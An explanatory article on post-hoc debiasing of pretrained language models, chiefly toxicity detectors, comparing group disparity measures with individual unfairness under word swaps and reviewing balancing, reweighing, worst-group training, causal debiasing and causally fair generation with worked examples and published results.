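# Post-hoc debiasing of pretrained language models, and why individual unfairness can remain high afterwards

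## What is post-hoc debiasing, and how are group and individual unfairness measured?

Post-hoc debiasing means changing a language model after pretraining so that it treats social groups more equally. The change may be further training, a differently worded prompt, or an edit that takes effect while the model runs. Researchers usually judge the result by measuring group unfairness, which means comparing averages across groups, such as the share of harmless comments about each group that the model wrongly flags as abusive. They can also measure individual unfairness by replacing the words in a text that name one group with words that name another and checking how much the model's output changes. A model with low group unfairness can still have high individual unfairness.

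### Pretraining and what comes after it

In pretraining, a model learns to predict hidden words or the next word in a very large body of unlabelled text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training on labelled examples of one task, such as comments that human raters have marked as toxic or harmless.

Bias can enter during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trace it in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* to prejudiced text, annotators who label according to their own views, and training samples whose mix of groups differs from that in the data the model is later used on. Fine-tuning can also amplify bias from pretraining. Li and colleagues call bias in the model's internal representations intrinsic, and bias in its answers on a particular task extrinsic. The measures defined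 below all measure extrinsic bias.

Developers debias models after pretraining largely because they have little choice. Few who deploy a model could pretrain it again on a cleaner corpus. Even fine-tuning is hard on models with billions of parameters, as Li and colleagues point out, and the owners of closed models do not let outsiders see the internal representations. Commercial models also receive general safety training, but the literature review in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which social biases remained afterwards.

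*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity detector trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It gave the sentence "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. The likely reason, found in earlier work, is that words such as "gay" appear unusually often in comments that raters label toxic, so a model learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. This detector was a small neural network without pretraining, but pretrained models have shown the same fault.

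Platforms are now replacing the tools they use for this work. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, goes out of service after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Meta and other companies are moving moderation to large language models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists inherent bias among the known risks of this change in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Testing for such bias is still patchy. Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate-speech detection, of which only 35.7% fully reported a fairness or bias analysis.

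### Encoder classifiers and generative models

Two designs for toxicity detectors recur in the research. The first uses an encoder, such as Google's BERT (2018), which reads a whole comment at once and turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. A small extra layer, the classification head, converts the vector into two probabilities, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic". Fine-tuning trains the head and usually adjusts the rest of the model as well. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) built detectors this way from BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, using comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw.

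A generative model produces text one word or word-piece at a time, and a user can give it a task without training it. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, a short definition of toxicity and a comment, and asked it to answer only yes or no. They did not change the model's parameters. The probability that the model assigns to "yes" can then serve as the toxicity score.

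The options for debiasing a model depend on how much access someone has to it. Someone who fine-tunes BERT controls the training examples and procedure, while a customer of a closed generative model controls little beyond the prompt. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* that outsiders must therefore look for bias in a closed model's responses to varied prompts.

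The two designs are often used together. DoorDash, a delivery company, filters the obvious cases in its chat messages with small, fast models and leaves the nuanced ones to a large language model (Pereira, 2026, *SafeChat*). Some hybrids combine features of both designs. PolicyLM takes a written policy as input, like a prompted model, and returns scores between 0 and 1, like a classifier (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

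### Where interventions act

| Point of action | What the debiaser changes | Examples for a toxicity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples for fine-tuning | Equal numbers of comments about each group; counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of comments with the group words exchanged and the label kept |
| Training objective | The quantity that training minimises | A penalty when a comment and its copy receive different scores; causal debiasing, which tries to keep the model from relying on group associations that do not determine the label |
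| Prompt | The instructions to a generative model | A fairness instruction, which tells the model not to rely on stereotypes; a few worked examples from each group |
| Activations | The internal vectors while the model runs | Removing the part of a vector that carries information about the group |
| Output | The score or the decision | A separate cut-off score for each group |

The usual names for these families can mislead. Surveys divide the methods into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, "pre-processing" means altering the data before fine-tuning. This happens after pretraining, so it counts as post-hoc debiasing despite its name. Authors also define the categories differently. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) classes changes to the way a model picks its next word as post-processing, whereas *Social Bias in Multilingual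 Language Models* (2025) puts them in a separate class, intra-processing. Grouping methods by the point at which they act avoids this disagreement.

The five points also differ in what information the system needs to make a decision. Using a separate cut-off for each group requires knowing which group each comment concerns, whereas a detector trained on altered data can be used without that information.

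### Group gaps

A group gap is the difference between social groups in some average. The simplest average is accuracy, the share of comments that the detector labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the detector flags as toxic, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it lets through. A high FPR for comments that mention Muslims means that a site removes a lot of harmless talk about Muslims, while a high FNR means that it leaves up a lot of abuse of them.

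Equal accuracy can hide differences in the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). Suppose a detector classifies 100 comments about each of two groups, and half of each group's comments are toxic. It flags ten harmless comments about the first group, misses ten toxic comments about the second, and makes no other errors. Accuracy is 90% for both groups, but the FPR and FNR each differ by 20 percentage points.

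To put the difference into a single number for any set of groups, Wang and colleagues use a disparity score:

$$\mathrm{Disp}_{\text{metric}} = \sum_{g \in G} \left|\, \text{metric}_g - \overline{\text{metric}}_G \,\right|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $\text{metric}_g$ is the accuracy, FPR or FNR for group $g$, and the bar marks the mean over the groups. With two groups, the score equals the absolute difference between them, because each lies half that difference from the mean. On Civil Comments, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy disparity of 2.05 percentage points between comments about black people and comments about white people. The FPR differed by 0.50 points and the FNR by 10.04. The score has no sign, so it does not show which group had the worse result.

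With three groups, the score is instead between one and one and a third times the gap between the best and worst groups. The same BERT model scored 18.07 for accuracy across Christians, Muslims and Jews, so the best and worst groups were between 13.6 and 18.1 points apart. Religion scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for race or gender.

Other group measures don't need correct labels. In hiring or lending, for example, auditors often compare acceptance rates, and demographic parity requires these rates to be equal across groups. Equality of odds is stricter about errors and requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups.

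### Individual unfairness, with one comment worked through

Individual unfairness (IU) starts from a single text. The sensitive words in it are those that reveal a protected attribute such as race, gender or religion. Exchanging them for the words of another group gives a swapped copy, and everything else in the text stays the same. If a text $x$ has $k$ swapped copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$, one for each other group, Wang and colleagues define

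$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x'_j) \,\right|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original $x$. That class stays fixed throughout. If the model labels the original non-toxic, $f$ is the probability of "non-toxic" for every copy as well, even for a copy that the model would itself label toxic.

For example, Garg and colleagues reported that their baseline detector gave "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.46, "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector labels all three sentences non-toxic, so $f$ is one minus the toxicity score.

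When the Muslim sentence is the original, its probability of being non-toxic is 0.54. The two copies have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.96, which average 0.84, so IU is |0.54 − 0.84| = 0.30. The table shows the same calculation with each sentence as the original. Its last column shows the measure that Garg and colleagues use, which takes the absolute difference from each copy before averaging.

| Original sentence | Probability of "non-toxic" | IU | Mean absolute difference |
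|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are Muslim | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The Jewish sentence seems almost perfectly fair by IU, yet changing "Jewish" to "Christian" moves its score by 0.24 and changing it to "Muslim" moves it by 0.18. These swap effects (the signed changes in score from a text to its copy) have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so IU can understate unfairness when there are three or more groups. With two groups, each text has only one copy, so nothing can cancel and the two measures agree.

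None of the three labels changes at a cut-off of 0.5, so the number of changed decisions would be zero. But a site that sent every comment above 0.4 to a moderator would send only the one about Muslims. Counting changed decisions is still a common alternative, and it is practical when a model returns a verdict without a probability. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 generative models that grade call-centre staff from transcripts, and the flip rate, or share of decisions that changed, ranged from 5.41% to 12.95%.

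A model's average IU is the mean IU over a test set. Wang and colleagues report it on a scale of 0 to 100. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.17 for race, a typical shift of about three percentage points. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from each group and left out comments with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

Unlike the error rates, IU does not depend on whether the model's predictions are correct. A detector that gave every comment the same score would have an IU of zero but be useless, so researchers also report accuracy.

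### Two traditions of individual fairness

The phrase "individual fairness" has two meanings in the literature. The older comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who ask that a system treat similar people similarly. They suppose a distance $d(x, y)$ between any two people, small when the two are alike in the respects that matter for the task, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$. The requirement is

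$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.) The hard part is the distance. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it in many cases, and they admit that justifying its availability is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

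They also wanted more than equal averages. They report that some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The interview rates then look fair, but a well-qualified candidate still misses out on an interview.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with the same person in a world where he or she belongs to another group. That takes a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone never uses race, and it overcharges that group anyway. Colour is here a proxy, a feature from which one can partly guess group membership. The test infers from the data how aggressive a given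 driver probably is, changes the driver's race in the model, and recomputes first the colour of the car and then the price. In symbols, let $\hat{Y}_{g}$ be the prediction that results when the causal model sets the person's group to $g$ and leaves the unobserved background factors, such as aggressiveness, as they are. For a person of group $a$ with other observed features $x$, the predictor is counterfactually fair if

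$$\Pr\left[\hat{Y}_{b} = y \mid x, a\right] = \Pr\left[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a\right]$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $b$.

Garg and colleagues applied a simpler version of the idea to text. They change only the identity words and require that no swap move the score by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. This avoids the need for a causal model of how people write, or for deciding what it would mean to change a person's race. However, swapping identity words leaves proxies unchanged. In the insurance example, a swap would change the race on the form but not the color of the car. In a comment, it would leave school names and dialect as they were. Someone must also decide which words to swap, and some swaps change what a sentence means, so not every change in the score is unfair.

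The two traditions overlap when a text and its swapped copy are defined to be at distance zero, because Dwork and colleagues' condition then requires identical outputs for both. IU measures how far the outputs depart from this requirement, averaged over the copies. It belongs to the tradition of Kusner and Garg, as do most measurements of individual fairness in debiased language models.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove that any algorithm that meets the causal criterion also satisfies demographic parity, a group measure, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to meet the criterion. A 2024 reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, disputes this equivalence in its title. Even if the equivalence holds for the causal criterion, it does not carry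 over to word swaps. A detector can give every comment the same score as its word-swapped copies and still flag comments about one group more often, because people write different things about different groups.

So an individual unfairness (IU) of zero does not guarantee equal group averages. In practice, it matters more whether equal group averages make individual decisions fair, because most debiasing aims for equal averages and most evaluations report them. When Wang and colleagues applied causal debiasing to BERT, the accuracy gap for race fell from 2.05 points to zero, but average IU rose from 3.17 to 3.83.

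## What does balancing the training data by group change?

Balancing changes how often the fine-tuning data pair each social group with each label. Developers add, drop or reweight examples so that a word such as "Muslim" no longer predicts on its own that a comment is toxic. In experiments, this has narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. The method does not train the model to give the same score to two texts that differ only in the group they mention.

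### How an identity word becomes evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the high toxicity scores of sentences such as "I am a gay man" to word counts in the training data. They had 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, then, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

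$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) \approx \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

A model can reduce its training error on such data by raising the score of any comment that contains the word. Doing the same for "atheist" would not have helped, since the word was about as common in toxic comments (0.09%) as in comments overall (0.10%).

For each of the worst-affected words, Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles until the proportion of toxic texts among those containing the word matched the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 passages without labeling them, on the assumption that encyclopedia text is harmless. When they checked 1,000 of the passages, 99.5% were harmless.

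They tested the result on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity word. The variation in false positive rates between identity words fell by 29%, and the variation in false negative rates by 16%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. A control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen passages did not improve, so the gain came from the balance, not the extra data. These were small networks without pretraining, but researchers have since applied the same idea to BERT and similar models.

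### Equal numbers and equal label shares

Group balance means that the training data contain the same number of examples about each group. Group-class balance means that the labels occur in the same proportions within each group. A dataset can have either kind of balance without the other.

Kamiran and Calders worked out a simple way to equalise the label proportions for tabular data such as job applications. Their method, reweighing, keeps every example and every label but gives each example a weight, as Kamiran and Calders (2011) explain in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. For an example about group $g$ with label $y$, the weight is

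$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the dataset that this combination would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and training multiplies each example's error by its weight.

In an invented set of 1,000 comments, 200 are about Muslims and 800 are about Christians. The set has 160 toxic comments, 80 of them about Muslims. Toxic comments about Muslims get a weight of 0.2 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.4.

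| Comments | Original count | Count after group balance | Weight in reweighing | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims, toxic | 80 | 200 | 0.40 | 32 |
| Muslims, harmless | 120 | 300 | 1.40 | 168 |
| Christians, toxic | 80 | 50 | 1.60 | 128 |
| Christians, harmless | 720 | 450 | 0.93 | 672 |
| Toxic share, Muslims | 40% | 40% | | 16% |
| Toxic share, Christians | 10% | 10% | | 16% |

Balancing by group makes the groups the same size, but a comment about Muslims is still four times as likely to be toxic. Reweighing removes that difference but leaves the group sizes at 200 and 800. A developer who wants equal group sizes and equal toxicity rates can give all four combinations of group and label the same total weight.

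Some training procedures cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, duplicating examples from the combinations that are too rare and dropping examples from those that are too common. They also tried deleting the group column, but this did not always remove the discrimination, because other columns acted as proxies for the group.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, measured how much the choice of balance matters. They trained a small classifier on vectors from an unmodified BERT to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography. The true positive rate for a profession is the share of people in it whom the classifier assigns to it. Their group gap was the difference in this rate between men and women, combined over all professions.

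| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Equal weight for men and women overall | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Equal numbers of men and women within each profession | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Equal weight for every combination of gender and profession | 74.7 | 7.4 |

Giving men and women equal total weight had almost no effect, because the biographies already included similar numbers of each and the imbalance was within professions. Correcting that imbalance narrowed the gap substantially but reduced accuracy, most of all when rare professions received as much weight as common ones.

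The balancing method also mattered. When Han and colleagues dropped examples until every combination of profession and group was equally frequent, only about 5,000 of 257,000 biographies remained and accuracy fell to 66.1%. But when they balanced groups only within each profession, dropping examples gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap than weighting them, so keeping all the data is not always best.

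### What balancing leaves in place

After reweighing, the group alone does not help predict the label. But a language model takes the whole text as input, and the group combined with other words can still help predict the label.

Suppose a balanced dataset has 100 comments about Muslims and 100 about Christians, and half of each are toxic. The word "attack" appears in 40 of the comments about Muslims, 36 of them toxic, and in 20 of the comments about Christians, 10 of them toxic. A model that learns these proportions will give a comment with "attack" a toxicity score of 0.90 if it is about Muslims and 0.50 if it is about Christians. Without "attack", the scores are 0.23 (14 of 60) and 0.50 (40 of 80). The average score is 0.50 for both groups, but changing which group a comment is about changes its score by 0.40 if it contains "attack" and by 0.27 if it doesn't.

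The training objective does not penalise this. With reweighing, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(g_i, y_i)\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of the model's output $f(x_i)$ against the label $y_i$. Each term involves one text and its label. No term compares $f(x_i)$ with the output for a swapped copy of $x_i$, so the loss can be low even when the two are far apart. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) differs in adding the swapped copies themselves to the training data.

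Balancing also leaves proxies such as dialect in the text. Han and colleagues tested its effect on a model that classified tweets in African American English and Standard American English as happy or sad. The training set was evenly split by dialect and by label, but 80% of the African American English tweets were happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English tweets. Balancing the number of tweets per dialect would change nothing, because the numbers were already equal. Balancing the dialects within each label reduced the gap between dialects from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. About two thirds of the gap therefore remained, even though dialect no longer predicted the label in the training data. Han and colleagues argue that differences in how groups use language can cause bias even in balanced data.

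Pretraining is another source of bias, and balancing does not address it directly. Li and colleagues cite GPT-3, an early large language model, which called "doctor" a masculine noun and answered "It's female" when asked about a nurse. Such associations are already in the model when fine-tuning begins, and the balanced dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for race on 8,000 comments. Fine-tuning will weaken an old association only to the extent that it causes errors on those comments.

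Reweighing also takes the labels as given. If raters marked harmless comments about a group as toxic, the weights change how much those mistakes count but do not correct them.

### Training for the worst-off group and retraining the last layer

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, worst-group training adjusts them as it goes. Its best-known form, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the largest average error found in any group:

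$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the average error on group $g$. In this research a "group" usually means a combination of identity and label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst. For a toxicity detector, this is one minus the highest false positive or false negative rate of any group.

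Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, while last-layer retraining requires group labels only for a much smaller set. The developer first fine-tunes the whole model as usual, then discards the classification head and trains a new one on held-out examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the held-out set has equally many examples of each combination, the method is called deep feature reweighting. It assumes that the model has learned useful features as well as misleading ones, and that the old head relied too heavily on the misleading ones.

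Retraining the head sometimes helped even when nobody had balanced the held-out examples by group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image datasets and two text datasets, one of them Civil Comments. They found that the improvement depended on the group balance of the held-out set. When that set was as imbalanced as the training data, retraining the head did no better than ordinary training. Variants that appeared to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to comments that the first model had misjudged. The evidence did not support the researchers' first explanation, which was that retraining helps because fine-tuning maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same vector but does not do this to held-out examples.

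Developers may not need to know which groups to balance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in the training texts and write a small program to detect each one. They kept the patterns that were statistically associated with a label, then edited them out of sample texts to check whether the classifier's prediction changed. They used the patterns that passed both checks as the groups for last-layer retraining. On Civil Comments, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled demographic groups.

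Average accuracy can fall much less than accuracy for the worst group rises. In the Civil Comments results of *Let Samples Speak* (2025), ordinary training reached 92.3% on average but only 57.1% on the worst group. A method that finds the groups by clustering, transforms the model's features and trains a new classifier on balanced samples reached 87.2% on average and 79.5% on the worst group. Because the method combines several changes, the gain cannot be attributed to balancing alone. Its score is also hard to compare with the 70.1% in *UNMASK*, because researchers use two versions of the dataset. Hill and colleagues explain that one version merges all identities into a single attribute and the other keeps them separate.

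### Group gaps and accuracy in balanced BERT models

Wang and colleagues directly measured the gaps between particular groups, which matters because those gaps can persist even when worst-group accuracy rises. They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary, group-balanced and group-class-balanced versions of Civil Comments, using the same number of training examples each time. The gaps below are their disparity scores in percentage points.

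| Attribute | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Ordinary | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 |
| Race | Group balance | 79.25 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 |
| Race | Group-class balance | 78.00 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 |
| Gender | Ordinary | 88.05 | 3.30 | 0.03 | 11.98 |
| Gender | Group balance | 87.25 | 2.80 | 1.73 | 5.38 |
| Gender | Group-class balance | 87.02 | 2.75 | 0.99 | 7.26 |
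| Religion | Ordinary | 85.93 | 18.07 | 5.77 | 30.90 |
| Religion | Group balance | 86.83 | 13.53 | 11.53 | 30.31 |
| Religion | Group-class balance | 85.77 | 14.73 | 3.09 | 33.14 |

Balancing changed accuracy by about one point at most, far less than in the biography experiment. Group balance more than halved the gender gap in false negatives but doubled the religion gap in false positives. Group-class balance reduced that religion gap but widened the race gap in false positives.

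Some of these changes are probably due to chance. With 2,000 test comments about each racial group, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than either method's change to the race gap. Retraining adds more variation. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, ordinary BERT's race gap was 1.63 points in accuracy instead of 2.05, and 8.85 points in false negatives instead of 10.04.

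The result for religion is more reliable because it also appeared with RoBERTa. Group balance raised the false positive gap from 6.59 to 11.36, while group-class balance lowered it to 3.89. But group-class balance also widened the false negative gap from 31.64 to 38.88 and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. On the Jigsaw dataset, group balance did not widen the false positive gap for either model, though that test had only 200 comments about each religion.

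Wang and colleagues cite Kamiran and Calders as the source of group balance, but Kamiran and Calders' reweighing method equalises label shares, not group sizes. The two sets of results may therefore not be a pure comparison of equal group sizes with equal label shares. Neither balancing method narrowed the race gap in false negatives for BERT, and both left the model with a higher average IU for race than ordinary fine-tuning did.

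## What does causal debiasing do, and what does it assume?

Balancing weakens the statistical link between a group word and a label. Causal debiasing explains this link by assuming that some features of a text determine its label, while others only tend to appear alongside them. In a film review, "brilliant" helps make the review positive, but "she" does not, even if the training data contain more praise for actresses than for actors. A model that relied only on the features that determine the label would give a text and its swapped copies the same score. Causal debiasing therefore aims at individual unfairness (IU) more directly than balancing does, but it needs more prior knowledge about words, labels and data.

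### Features that determine the label and features that accompany it

Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Debias*, describe a text $X$ as a mixture of causal factors $C$ and non-causal factors $N$. Only $C$ determines the label $Y$, but $C$ and $N$ can be correlated, so ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for using either. Zhou and colleagues add the condition

$$Y \perp N \mid C$$

which means that for anyone who already knows the causal factors, the non-causal ones carry no further information about the label.

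The division between $C$ and $N$ depends on the task. In sentiment classification, adjectives are usually causal and pronouns are not. In coreference resolution, where a model works out whom "she" refers to, the pronoun is essential evidence.

### How Causal-Debias trains a model

Zhou and colleagues debiased during fine-tuning because earlier methods debiased the pretrained model first, and the bias often returned during fine-tuning. One of these methods, Auto-Debias, lowered BERT's score on a test of gender associations from 0.35 to 0.14. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the score rose to 0.38, higher than the 0.29 of a BERT model fine-tuned without debiasing.

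Causal-Debias works in four steps:

1. The developer takes a list of sensitive words, such as "he" and "she", and a list of stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", and collects the training sentences that contain any of them. The list of sensitive words stands in for $N$, which nobody can observe directly.
2. A program adds a swapped copy of each sentence that contains a sensitive word, with the same label. A reviewer's remark that "he hasn't lost his touch" gets a copy about a woman.
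3. The program searches 183,060 sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and other sources for those most similar to the originals and the copies, and adds them. This gives the model more varied examples of each group.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on all of these sentences with an extra term in the loss.

In the third step, the added sentence may have a different label from the original, because two sentences with similar vectors can have different labels. In the published example, both sentences are positive.

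The extra term treats each group as a separate environment. Let $R_n$ be the model's average error when the sensitive words refer to group $n$. Then

$$L_{\text{invariant}} = \mathrm{E}_n(R_n) + \mathrm{Var}_n(R_n)$$

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{prediction}} + \tau\, L_{\text{invariant}}$$

where $L_{\text{prediction}}$ is the ordinary loss for the task and $\tau$ sets the strength of the debiasing. (The published formula minimises over $\tau$, apparently a misprint, since training adjusts the parameters $\theta$.) The error is the Wasserstein distance between the prediction and the correct label. With two labels, this is the probability that the model gives to the wrong one. The variance is zero when the average error is the same for every group.

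Zhou and colleagues describe the aim as equal predictions for a sentence and its counterpart. Their formula, however, compares averages. Take two invented positive reviews, each in a version with "he" and a version with "she":

| Review | Probability of "positive" with "he" | Probability of "positive" with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

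The average error is 0.20 for both groups, so the variance term is zero, yet swapping the pronoun changes each score by 0.20. The other loss terms still push all the errors down, and the swap effects would disappear if every error reached zero. Until then, the loss does not penalise swap effects that cancel out.

The published results concern a different kind of bias. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) checks whether a model's internal vectors place male words closer to career and science, for example, and female words closer to family and art. A score of zero means no difference. These are the 2023 results for gender with BERT:

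| Task | SEAT, ordinary fine-tuning | SEAT, Causal-Debias | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Causal-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.29 | 0.11 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.18 | 0.11 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Question answering | 0.37 | 0.15 | 91.3 | 91.6 |

For race, the SEAT score after training on film reviews fell from 0.30 to 0.11. The method sometimes hurt performance, as when RoBERTa's score for grammatical acceptability dropped from 57.6 to 54.1. Zhou and colleagues warn that these results don't show complete debiasing, because such tests can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent. They also did not measure how much decisions change when the group changes. Wang and colleagues did, and found that after causal debiasing BERT's average IU rose for race and religion but fell for gender.

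### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Causal-Debias uses the same loss for every task. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right penalty depends on how the labels came about. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if the attribute had been $z$. This covers proxies such as dialect as well as the sensitive words.

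Nobody can observe both versions of a real text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for traces that invariance must leave in ordinary data. These differ between two situations:

| | The text causes the label | The label causes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Readers see a product review and vote on whether it is helpful | A customer decides on a star rating and writes a review to match |
| Condition on an invariant predictor | $f(X) \perp Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
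| Meaning | Scores have the same distribution in every group | Scores have the same distribution in every group among texts with the same label |
| Related group measure | Demographic parity | Equality of odds |

The corresponding penalties measure how far apart the groups' score distributions are, either overall (the marginal penalty) or separately for each label (the conditional penalty).

Suppose that 80% of older customers and 40% of younger customers are satisfied, and that their opinions determine what they write. A perfect model that ignores every sign of age will rate 80% of the older customers' reviews and 40% of the younger customers' reviews as positive. The marginal penalty applies to this difference even though the ratings are correct. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model detect the writer's age and adjust the score, which makes it more sensitive to age. In Veitch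 and colleagues' experiments, the wrong penalty increased sensitivity to swaps.

In toxicity detection, the text normally causes the label, because raters read a finished comment. If the label is meant to record whether the author intended an insult, the label causes the text. Data collection also matters, because an invariant predictor no longer has to satisfy the marginal condition when texts have been selected by label and attribute together, as in group-class balancing.

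Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The two film reviews above satisfy both conditions because the two scores are 0.90 and 0.70 with either pronoun, and both reviews are positive.

### Causal debiasing of generated text

A generative model may invent several facts about a person, and the person's group can influence each of them. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use the example of an analyst who requests a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, job and salary. They divide the average difference in salary between men and women into three parts:

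$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effect} + \text{spurious effect}$$

The direct effect is the part that remains when education and job stay the same. The indirect effect passes through education or job. The spurious effect comes from background characteristics, such as age, that are correlated with sex in the population.

Causally Fair Generation (CFG) takes the choice of facts away from the language model. It identifies the variables in the request, estimates their distribution from survey data, and obtains a causal diagram from a repository or another language model. The user then chooses which effects to remove, and can keep pathways that seem legitimate, such as those through education, under what discrimination law calls business necessity.

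CFG adjusts the population data while preserving ranks. For instance, to remove the direct effect of sex on salary, it gives a woman at the 70th percentile among comparable women the salary at the 70th percentile among comparable men. It then draws a set of facts from the adjusted distribution and instructs the language model to write a story that contains them.

Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four open models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, using three US surveys from 2023 and a synthetic population with known causal effects. A language model extracted the facts from the stories, and these facts matched the values CFG had drawn in at least 98.7% of cases. The table shows the average size of the effects on final outcomes such as salary or diabetes, in percentage points.

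| What the user removed | Effect measured | In the population data | In CFG's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Direct effect | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | Indirect effect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | Spurious effect | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three | Total gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |

With all three removed, the 95% confidence interval for the total gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When the user exempted pathways through education, the salary gap in the synthetic population fell only from 9.27 points to 4.15, and much of what remained may be the difference the user chose to keep.

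CFG also guarantees that two requests differing only in the person's sex have the same probability of producing any given set of facts, provided that the user removes every effect of sex on the generated facts and the causal assumptions hold. This satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for requests at distance zero. The guarantee does not cover the wording, because the language model is still given the person's sex when it writes and may describe the same career differently for a man and a woman. It also fails if the user supplies a real woman's education, because her sex may already have affected that fact, and CFG would have to overwrite it to remove the effect.

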